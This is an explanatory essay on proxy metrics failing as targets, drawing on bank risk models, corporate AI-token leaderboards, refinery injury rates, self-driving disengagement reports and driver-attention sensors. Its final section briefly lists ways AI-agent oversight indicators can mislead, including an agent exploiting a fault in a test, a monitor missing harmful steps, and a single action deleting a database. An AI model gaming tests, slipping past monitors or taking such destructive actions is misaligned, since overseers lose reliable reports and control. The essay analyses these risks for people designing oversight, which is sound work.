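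Danielsson and Shin give the stock market crash of October 1987 as a real example. Many investors then used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell to limit their losses. It would have worked for a single fund in a large market. But investors were managing tens of billions of dollars under similar rules, and their selling added to the Dow Jones index's fall of almost 23% in one day. How much it added is still disputed, because investors who did not use the strategy also sold heavily.

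This is Goodhart's original idea in a new setting. A volatility estimate comes from a period when banks reacted to prices in many different ways, and it can fail once a common limit makes them react alike. Better data about each bank wouldn't solve the problem, because the risk comes from their combined behavior.

### Would a cruder measure be safer?

The case for basing capital requirements on banks' models rather than a simple ratio starts with what went wrong under simple rules. The first Basel rules, from 1988, gave almost every loan to a company the same weight. A loan to a solid manufacturer needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskier borrower. The rules also required no capital for most unused credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered 364-day lines.

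Lehman's net leverage and the ratio that European banks improved at each quarter end were also fairly simple ratios. Banks can also inflate the capital figure in a capital ratio. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, studied a 2011 exercise in which the European Banking Authority required large banks to raise their capital ratios. Banks substantially increased their reported capital by reducing "regulatory adjustments", the corrections that turn accounting capital into the figure regulators use. They did so without a matching rise in actual equity or a fall in risk. The effect varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

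A crude ratio ignores differences in risk, so a bank can take more risk for the same capital. A risk model can account for those differences but gives the bank more room to understate its risk. Using both is attractive because if a bank games one, the other may still constrain it.

The Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes the international standards, has done roughly this. Its revised rules for trading risk replace 99% VaR with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The change makes almost no difference if results follow a bell curve, because expected shortfall is then 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33. It would matter a great deal for Account B, which has rare and very large losses. But expected shortfall still depends on the bank's data and assumptions, so a spreadsheet that halves the volatility estimate also halves expected shortfall.

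The second change, the output floor, addresses that more directly. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas would give. If the standard formulas imply $10 billion of capital and the bank's own models imply $5 billion, the bank must hold $7.25 billion, and lowering its models' risk estimates further won't reduce that. But making its loans safer won't reduce it either unless the standard formulas reflect the improvement, which brings back some of the old incentive to pick the riskier of two loans with the same risk weight.

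Implementation is well behind the committee's original target of 2022. The European Union began to phase in the floor in January 2025, starting at 50%, but postponed the new rules for trading risk until 2027. Britain planned to start in January 2027 but to delay the use of banks' own models for trading risk until January 2028. On 19 March 2026, the US federal banking agencies proposed new capital rules for banks of every size, according to a Simpson Thacher commentary on Columbia Law School's blog. In several large banking systems, VaR will therefore still have been helping to set the capital that banks hold against trading losses years after the London Whale.

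## Can displaying a number make it a target when nobody is paid for it?

A bank has a financial reason to care about its VaR, because reporting a lower figure reduces the capital it needs. Many dashboards offer no financial reward. They only rank people, give the leaders a title, show the ranking to colleagues and managers, and update it every few minutes or days. If these features alone can change what people do, an overseer can turn a number into a target just by displaying it. Some of the most direct experiments on this come from finance, and the best-known recent cases come from technology companies that ranked staff by how much they used AI.

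### Rankings without prizes

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the laboratory version, each professional started with €90 and made eight investment decisions in a row, each time dividing their money between a safe asset that paid 1.5% and a risky one that paid 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could also borrow to put up to 200% of their money into the risky asset.

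Some participants saw only their own results. Others also saw an anonymous table after each round that ranked the six members of their group by wealth. A high rank earned nothing, but professionals who were behind still took more risk when they could see the ranking. Students reacted only when their pay depended on rank.

In an early draft of the paper (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016), which covers 204 professionals, those in the bottom half of a visible ranking put 116–120% of their wealth into the risky asset, about 30 percentage points more than professionals in the same places who saw no ranking. Those in first place invested about 95% whether or not they saw the ranking. For someone in the bottom half, seeing the ranking raised the standard deviation of each round's result from about 14% of wealth to about 19%, but raised the expected return only from about 3.3% to 4.0%. The risky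 asset paid more on average, so the extra risk wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a manager who displayed such a ranking to encourage weaker traders would mostly have led them to take bigger bets.

The draft also reported that the ranking raised risk-taking across all professionals by about 19 points, but that result did not hold in the published study's larger laboratory sample. *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) reused that sample, in which 78 professionals saw no ranking and 102 did. The average share in the risky asset was 97.0% without the ranking and 104.4% with it, a difference too small to rule out chance. The effect on people who were behind remained, but an overseer who watched only average risk could easily have missed it.

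Paying for rank seems to have added little to the effect of displaying it. In one version of the draft's experiment, the top three in each group shared all the money and the bottom three got nothing. Professionals in this version put an average of 110.8% into the risky asset, compared with 104.1% for those who saw an unpaid ranking, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 72 people in the paid group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

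People who are behind have usually just lost money, and they may gamble to win it back whether or not they see a ranking. The draft adjusted for this statistically. *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020) dealt with it more directly by having a computer assign the ranks at random. The 805 American professionals in the study received starting amounts that ranged from $31.50 to $54 in steps of $4.50 within each group of six. Each person then chose between a guaranteed $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18.

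Both options were worth $2.25 on average, but only the gamble could move anyone up the ranking. If everyone else chose the safe option, a win would move the person in last place up one rank. Low-ranked professionals gambled more, even with the money of real clients who had agreed to bear any losses. Making the clients more visible to them didn't remove the effect. People with less money usually take less risk, so the low-ranked professionals' smaller starting amounts should have made them gamble less. However, everyone in this experiment saw a ranking, so it tests the effect of having a low rank, not the effect of displaying the ranking.

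Finance professionals may also be unusually sensitive to rankings. In a survey by the same researchers, finance professionals cared more about relative performance than the general population or academics did, and nearly as much as professional athletes did.

### An audience and a faster screen

Lindner and colleagues also tested the effect of an audience by telling some of their 864 students and 330 professionals in advance that the winner or loser of each group would be named to everyone in the room. Students then took more risk on average, but professionals did not. The researchers suggest that the professionals had already absorbed the desire to do well in front of others, so a private ranking was enough to make those who were behind take more risk. The audience was mostly strangers, so a ranking that a manager can see could have a stronger effect.

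How often a screen refreshes could also affect risk-taking, possibly in the opposite direction from a ranking. The risky asset in these experiments has an average half-yearly return of 3.6%. If its returns follow a bell curve, an investor who checks it every five years sees a loss about 24% of the time, compared with 41% for one who checks every half-year and 49% for one who checks every trading day. People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains may therefore avoid a worthwhile investment because they look at it too often, which economists call myopic loss aversion. Kirchler and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Haigh and List that found a stronger effect in professional traders than in students. A screen that constantly updates gains and losses might make traders more cautious, while a ranking on the same screen makes those near the bottom less cautious.

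### The token leaderboards of 2026

Technology companies have recently tried something similar with AI use, which they measure in tokens. A token is a unit of text that an AI model processes, about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate, and companies usually pay by the token.

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that an employee of Meta had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it tracked more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each. The top user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times as much.

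Some Meta employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their token totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which relays The Information's report. Unnamed Meta engineers gave a similar account to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter. They said people at the top of the leaderboard did throwaway work, and one mentioned outages that seemed to come from careless AI-written code.

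The cost is uncertain. Using a price of $5 per million tokens, Munis values the top user's tokens at more than $1.4 million. At that price, the whole company's use would have cost about $300 million. Gergely estimates that the company's use would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thinks Meta gets a discount and may have paid something over $100 million.

The leaderboard went down two days after the news broke. A message on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) instead attributes the closure to worries about rewarding consumption. ("Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.) The message and Meta's statement are closer to the event, and neither gives waste as the reason.

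Amazon's leaderboard is a better test of whether a company can display a number without making it a target. In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it. Roytburg (2026), who relays the report in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, adds that Amazon had told staff their token use would not count in performance reviews. Several unnamed employees told the newspaper they thought managers were watching it anyway.

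Their caution was reasonable, even if Amazon meant what it said. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that a manager will hold low usage against them, and that this would cost them $10,000 in pay. The expected loss is $500. Leaving an agent running costs the employee almost nothing, because the company pays for the tokens. To remove the pressure, Amazon would have had to convince employees that the chance was very close to zero, which is difficult while managers can see their usage.

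Gergely also describes fear of ranking low at Microsoft, which had its own token leaderboard. An unnamed engineer there wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", rather than to reach the top. The engineer asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build features only to throw them away. This resembles the laggards' behaviour in the ranking experiments, although the engineer was also worried about job security.

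At Salesforce, according to another unnamed engineer, a small program on each developer's screen updated their token spending every 15 minutes and showed the minimum the company expected. Developers could also look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed to be slightly above average. This habit can keep pushing the average up. If everyone aims for 5% above the previous week's average, the average more than triples in six months. If only half the staff do this and the others stay at the original level, the average settles about 5% above where it started, or about 80% above if nine in ten do it.

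Nearly all the evidence of padding comes from unnamed employees, and several of the articles repeat the same original reports. But the accounts are consistent across four companies, and executives responded as if the problem was real. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Amazon retired its ranking, and a Microsoft executive emailed staff that the company was not trying to maximize tokens. Padding therefore very probably happened, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much of total token use it made up.

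These cases also don't separate the effect of the display from the effect of money. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it introduced a review system with bonuses of 200% or more for its best performers. Employees may not have been paid per token, but they had good reason to think their usage could affect their pay.

### Was more use the point?

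Perhaps the companies just wanted people to use AI more. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. One longtime Meta engineer, also unnamed, suspected that the company wanted records of real use to train its next coding model, but added that nobody had said so. If the goal was more use, the token count measured it fairly directly, and the leaderboard worked, though it was expensive.

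This view is partly right, because a leaderboard probably does get some people to try a tool they would otherwise have ignored. But padding is a problem even if the goal is more use. An engineer who asks for answers they could look up faster learns little, and discarded projects may be poor training data. Some executives also treated tokens as a sign of productivity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

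Ankit Jain, the founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that the mistake was to take a measure meant to get people started and use it to manage performance. That would explain why the same number could be useful in its first months and misleading later. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organization measured the impact of AI by token use, and 57% called this an ineffective way to gauge real value.

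In 2025, Shopify had a leaderboard that celebrated the heaviest token users. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, told Gergely that the company had since renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Token spending still appears there and on staff profiles. If someone's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off their access until they renew it. These cutoffs have caught runaway agents and software bugs. Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are working on.

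Gergely thinks this approach worked, and the conversations probably helped most, because they discourage padding by making it embarrassing. But the evidence is the account of the executive in charge, who is at least named. Shopify also made several changes, so we can't tell whether the new name had any effect.

### More activity without gaming

High token use that produces little doesn't prove that anyone is padding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that had set a target for merged pull requests rather than token use. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

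Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer who submitted pull requests. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. An overseer who saw only those figures might have suspected developers of padding their token use, although the company's target was for pull requests, not tokens.

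The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Splitting each piece of work in two would have been the easiest way to fake this increase, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

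The timing is also evidence against gaming. Output rose by only about 10% when the target took effect. Most of the gain came after each developer started using AI, and it grew as they used it more. He et al. compared developers with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, and their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests. They acknowledge that developers chose when to start using AI, and some of their other methods gave smaller effects. Larger pull requests are also weak evidence of value, because an AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

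The count did miss a change in how people checked the code:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The company had about 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, and each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would not detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

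A merged pull request once usually meant that another person had looked at the code. That became less true mainly because AI made code easier to write while human attention stayed scarce. The target may have contributed by speeding up AI adoption and by counting code but not review, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks. He et al. cannot separate the target's direct effect from the effects of other changes at the company during the same period.

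A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), shows that activity can increase much more than results. They combined public records from the code-sharing site GitHub with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of these tools.

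| What they counted | Output after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who displayed lines of code would see a seventeenfold improvement, while one who displayed releases would see 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare each release. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two matter equally at the start, the output of a stage is:

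(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI-produced work that reaches the stage and H is the human effort available there, with both starting at 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but output has a ceiling under any weights that give human effort a share.

The number of releases is also a proxy. Demirer and colleagues also found that, across four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, a count that nobody has faked can rise a great deal without users benefiting much more.

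### Which features of a display have been shown to matter?

For some features of a display there are controlled comparisons, while for others there are only stories from companies.

| Feature | Experimental evidence | Company cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private ranking | Professionals who were behind took more risk | None here, as the company rankings were visible to others |
| Public naming of winners or losers | Students took more risk on average, but professionals did not | Meta's top 250 |
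| Frequent updates | Loss aversion could make frequent checking discourage risk | Salesforce's 15-minute updates |
| Titles | Not tested in these experiments | Meta |
| Visibility to managers | Not tested in these experiments | Amazon, Microsoft |
| A less competitive name | Not tested in these experiments | Shopify |

The experiments and the company reports also concern different behaviour. People in the investment games could climb the ranking only by making money, so the games show that a ranking can change how much risk people take, but they didn't test whether it makes people fake a number. Kirchler and colleagues cite a closer experiment, in which Charness and colleagues (2014) found that showing people their rank on a task encouraged unethical behaviour. That finding makes the reports from Meta and Amazon more believable, but an overseer can't use it to estimate how much padding to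 expect from a leaderboard at work.

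## What do injury rates, self-driving disengagements and driver-attention sensors show?

Safety managers outside finance and software also rely on proxies, usually because the accidents they fear are too rare to count. Oil companies have counted minor injuries, California has counted how often test drivers took over from self-driving cars, and Tesla has measured whether drivers' hands were on the steering wheel. Most of what went wrong has a simpler explanation than gaming the numbers, though people have accused users of all three measures of doing that.

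### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. An instrument showed the level in the tower falling when it was rising. Liquid overflowed into a drum, shot out of its stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

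The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries. It found that BP had greatly improved personal safety but had not emphasized process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to a panel statement quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

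The injury rate was an easy choice because American employers have to record work injuries anyway, and a large site has enough of them to show a trend within a year or two. The choice also had a theory behind it. In 1931 the safety engineer Herbert Heinrich argued that minor accidents vastly outnumber serious ones and tend to share their causes, so preventing the small ones should prevent the large ones too. This is plausible for falls, because a slip that bruises one worker could kill another. It is much less convincing for explosions, because handrails and gloves don't stop corrosion or repair a level gauge. The people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit, and more personal care would hardly have helped them.

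At a hypothetical refinery, 2,000 workers each work 2,000 hours a year, and 20 of them are injured. The usual injury rate is cases per 200,000 hours worked, so here it is 1.0. Better boots and handrails then cut injuries to ten, while postponed maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. The injury rate halves, but expected deaths from explosions quadruple, from 0.075 to 0.3 a year. In most years there is no explosion, so managers see only the lower injury rate.

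Regulators also relied on injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. An investigator at the Chemical Safety Board explained that OSHA focused on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes. A low injury rate could therefore both reassure the company and make inspections less likely.

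The main fault was that the injury rate had never been a good measure of explosion risk. Pressure to meet injury targets may have made this worse, since rewarding fewer injuries can draw effort away from process safety, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But there is little evidence that anyone at BP faked the figures, and the Baker panel treated the fall in injuries as a real achievement.

### Deepwater Horizon and the indicators that followed

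Five years later, BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico with a hired rig, Deepwater Horizon. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. That evening, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and it counted this towards executives' bonuses. Such a claim is possible because even a deadly accident can barely change a large company's injury rate. If a company has 18,000 workers on 2,000 hours a year, an accident that kills 11 people and injures 17 adds only about 0.16 to its number of cases per 200,000 hours. Like a position count, this rate ignores size, so a death counts the same as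 a broken finger. The bonuses certainly created pressure to meet the target, but it's much harder to show that they contributed to the blowout.

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to use new indicators of safety performance. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for refineries and petrochemical plants that sorts such indicators into four tiers. The first tier counts larger releases of dangerous material, and the second counts smaller ones. The third counts events that challenged the safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open, and the fourth covers a site's own measures, such as overdue inspections.

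These indicators are more closely related to the causes of explosions than injury rates are. But there is still little evidence that they predict major accidents, and that will probably remain true for some time. Suppose 150 refineries have a total of 15 major accidents in ten years, and an indicator correctly identifies the half with twice the risk of the others. On average, the riskier half will have ten of the accidents and the safer half five. A useless indicator would produce a split at least that favourable about 15% of the time by chance. Ten years of data therefore might not be enough to distinguish a good indicator from a useless one.

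They could instead test whether small releases predict larger ones, since larger releases are more common than disasters. But somebody would still have to show that the larger releases predict disasters. Pressure to meet targets can also distort the lower-tier measures, because a manager can reduce the number of overdue inspections by extending their deadlines instead of doing them.

The Safety+Health article *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board sees significant advances since 2005, including safer siting of trailers and a standard on worker fatigue. Because several changes happened together, even a clear fall in accidents wouldn't show how much the new indicators had contributed.

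### What a disengagement counts

California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements since 2014. Under the old rule, a disengagement meant that the self-driving mode switched off after detecting a failure, or that the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. People were concerned about crashes with nobody at the wheel. Test drivers prevent many of those crashes, so counting takeovers was a sensible way to learn from near misses. Disengagements were also frequent enough to count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in 2019 as 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles.

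The reported disengagement rate is roughly the number of difficult moments the car encounters per million miles, multiplied by the share of those moments in which a person or the system ends self-driving mode, multiplied by the share of these events the company chooses to report. The table uses invented figures for the same car with the same software.

| Test programme | Difficult moments per million miles | Share that end in a takeover | Share of takeovers reported | Reported disengagements per million miles |
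| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City streets, cautious driver, broad reporting | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 400 |
| Quiet suburbs instead | 200 | 50% | 80% | 80 |
| Less cautious driver instead | 1,000 | 20% | 80% | 160 |
| Narrow reporting instead | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| All three changes | 200 | 20% | 20% | 8 |

The disengagement count falls fiftyfold, although the car drives no better. Testing in quiet suburbs is safer but gives little evidence of how the car would cope downtown. The less cautious driver also lowers the count, but makes the test more dangerous. This worry is realistic because *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier research in which drivers who trusted the system less took over sooner.

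The product also leaves out the number that matters most, the share of difficult moments that would have ended in a crash if nobody had stepped in. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, tried to estimate this share in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles. The company simulated what would have happened after each disengagement if the driver had done nothing, and reported the cases that ended in contact. That is a better measure if the simulations are realistic, but outsiders don't have the data to check whether they are.

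The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes these reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. They also left out commercial service under a deployment permit, so a company's record could get worse if it moved its most reliable routes into commercial service and left only the harder miles in the test figures.

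*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general mistake, in which people use monitoring data to compare systems. The reports were good enough for tracking what one company was doing, but became a poor measure when people used them to decide which company was safest.

The evidence that companies gamed their disengagement numbers is weak, although they had a motive to keep the published number low and the rule gave them discretion. Two firms with very different rates may have chosen different roads for good engineering reasons. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for dropping the reports doesn't mention manipulation. It accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are discretionary or routine and don't indicate a failure. The industry had an interest in making that argument, since it wanted to report less about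 its own problems, but Lin and colleagues reach a similar view of the data without that interest.

### California's new measures

The DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that ended disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what companies must report instead, in addition to crashes and miles driven. The last column of the table lists possible gaps in each definition.

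| New report | What counts | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | A takeover that the company puts down to caution |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it | A car that blocks the lane for a while, then drives on |
| Hard braking, in testing only | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | A car that brakes too gently |

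The immobilization report fills a serious gap, because officials had been learning about stranded cars from social media and the news. But it might have missed much of the best-known case. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars eventually completed their trips. If they did so without a human driver, those stops would not meet the new definition, no matter how long the cars blocked the road.

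The braking report is more objective, since a computer can produce it from the car's own data, but a developer could tune the car to avoid reports and make it less safe in an emergency. From 35 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 17 metres, while one that brakes at 4.9, just below the threshold, needs about 25 metres. Nobody has shown that developers do this, and the rules are too new to tell. Companies had 120 days to start reporting, so the deadline would fall around late August 2026.

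### Crashes per mile

Crash counts are a closer measure of the underlying risk, provided the distance driven is also known. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* summarizes a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Its researchers read Waymo's crash reports and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places and years.

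That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with roughly 4 for human drivers. The estimate is based on only 64 crashes, so the 95% range for the reduction is about 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to compare, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

Other studies support this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Claims are a useful second indicator because they don't depend on the company's description of a crash.

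These rates have limits too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be hurt. And 50 million miles is too few to judge deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over that distance.

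Operators other than Waymo rarely publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates. It uses reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The share of crashes that involved no other vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. This comparison can't show which group crashes more often, but it can show how the federal data are misleading.

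One problem is towing, which researchers normally treat as a sign of a serious crash. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes as they do for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious. A tow was a reasonable proxy for damage until fleets began to use tow trucks for a different purpose, so the proxy failed because conditions changed.

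Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and in 66% of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because trips with passengers may happen on different roads and at different times of day from trips without them.

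How companies write their reports also affects the results. Jang used a language model to identify, from the companies' written accounts, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model gave that answer in only seven. Jang thinks the model's answers reflected the operators' framing. That is a reason to distrust the written accounts, though a one-sided description of an accident does not prove an attempt to manipulate the statistics.

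### Hands on the wheel as a sign of attention

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The risk is that the driver stops paying attention. For years Tesla monitored attention mainly by checking for force on the steering wheel, and the car warned the driver if it detected none. This was convenient because cars with electric power steering already measure that force.

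In an ordinary car, steering is decent evidence of attention, since a driver who stops steering soon leaves the lane. With Autopilot on, the car stays in its lane anyway, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. An attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a warning. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, called steering-wheel force a poor surrogate for how engaged a driver is.

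Suppose drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and the sensor detects a hand in 90% of attentive moments and 70% of inattentive ones. A reading of "hands on" then lowers the chance that the driver is inattentive only from 10% to about 8%. Like the light at Three Mile Island, it offers far more reassurance than information. (The percentages are invented, but the reading will be weak whenever inattentive drivers usually keep a hand on the wheel.)

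On 12 December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla admitted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, a software update, added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure is itself a proxy, because it counts cars with the new software without measuring whether their drivers pay more attention.

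Within months, in April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 cars had crashed after being updated. Auto Dealer Today adds that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, and that the agency's own tests had raised concerns. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by October 2026.

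The metric failed here because automation made steering a poor measure of attention. Target pressure may also have contributed, since drivers can satisfy the warnings by keeping a hand on the wheel without looking up. But "misuse" in the recall covers both ordinary inattention and deliberate evasion, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much each contributes.

Several carmakers, including Tesla, now also use a camera inside the car to check where the driver is looking. This should be a better proxy for attention than steering sensors. If drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and the camera detects eyes on the road in 95% of attentive moments and 20% of inattentive ones, then a driver whose eyes are detected on the road has about a 2% chance of being inattentive. But people can look at the road while thinking about something else. Ford's BlueCruise watches drivers with a camera,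 and NHTSA began investigating it in 2024 after two fatal crashes in which cars using it hit stationary vehicles. Neither those crashes nor the 20 crashes among two million Teslas can show whether cameras work better than steering sensors or whether the Tesla recall worked. Researchers would need crash rates per mile of assisted driving for similar cars with and without each change.

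## How do these problems appear in the oversight of AI agents?

Permission prompts for AI agents have much the same problem as Tesla's steering-wheel sensor had. Many coding agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. The software records the click, but not whether the user read the command.

Approvals are one of several indicators that people now use to watch agents. The table lists common ones and the risk each stands for.

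| Indicator | What overseers use it to judge | What else could make it look reassuring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions taken, such as commands or trades | How much chance the agent has had to do harm | Very few actions, one of which deletes a database |
| Approvals | Whether a person has checked risky actions | Users who click without reading |
| Interventions | How often the agent goes wrong | Users who have stopped watching |
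| Flagged steps | How often the agent attempts something harmful | A monitor that misses harmful steps |
| Test scores | What the agent can do, or how safely it behaves | An agent that exploits a fault in the test |

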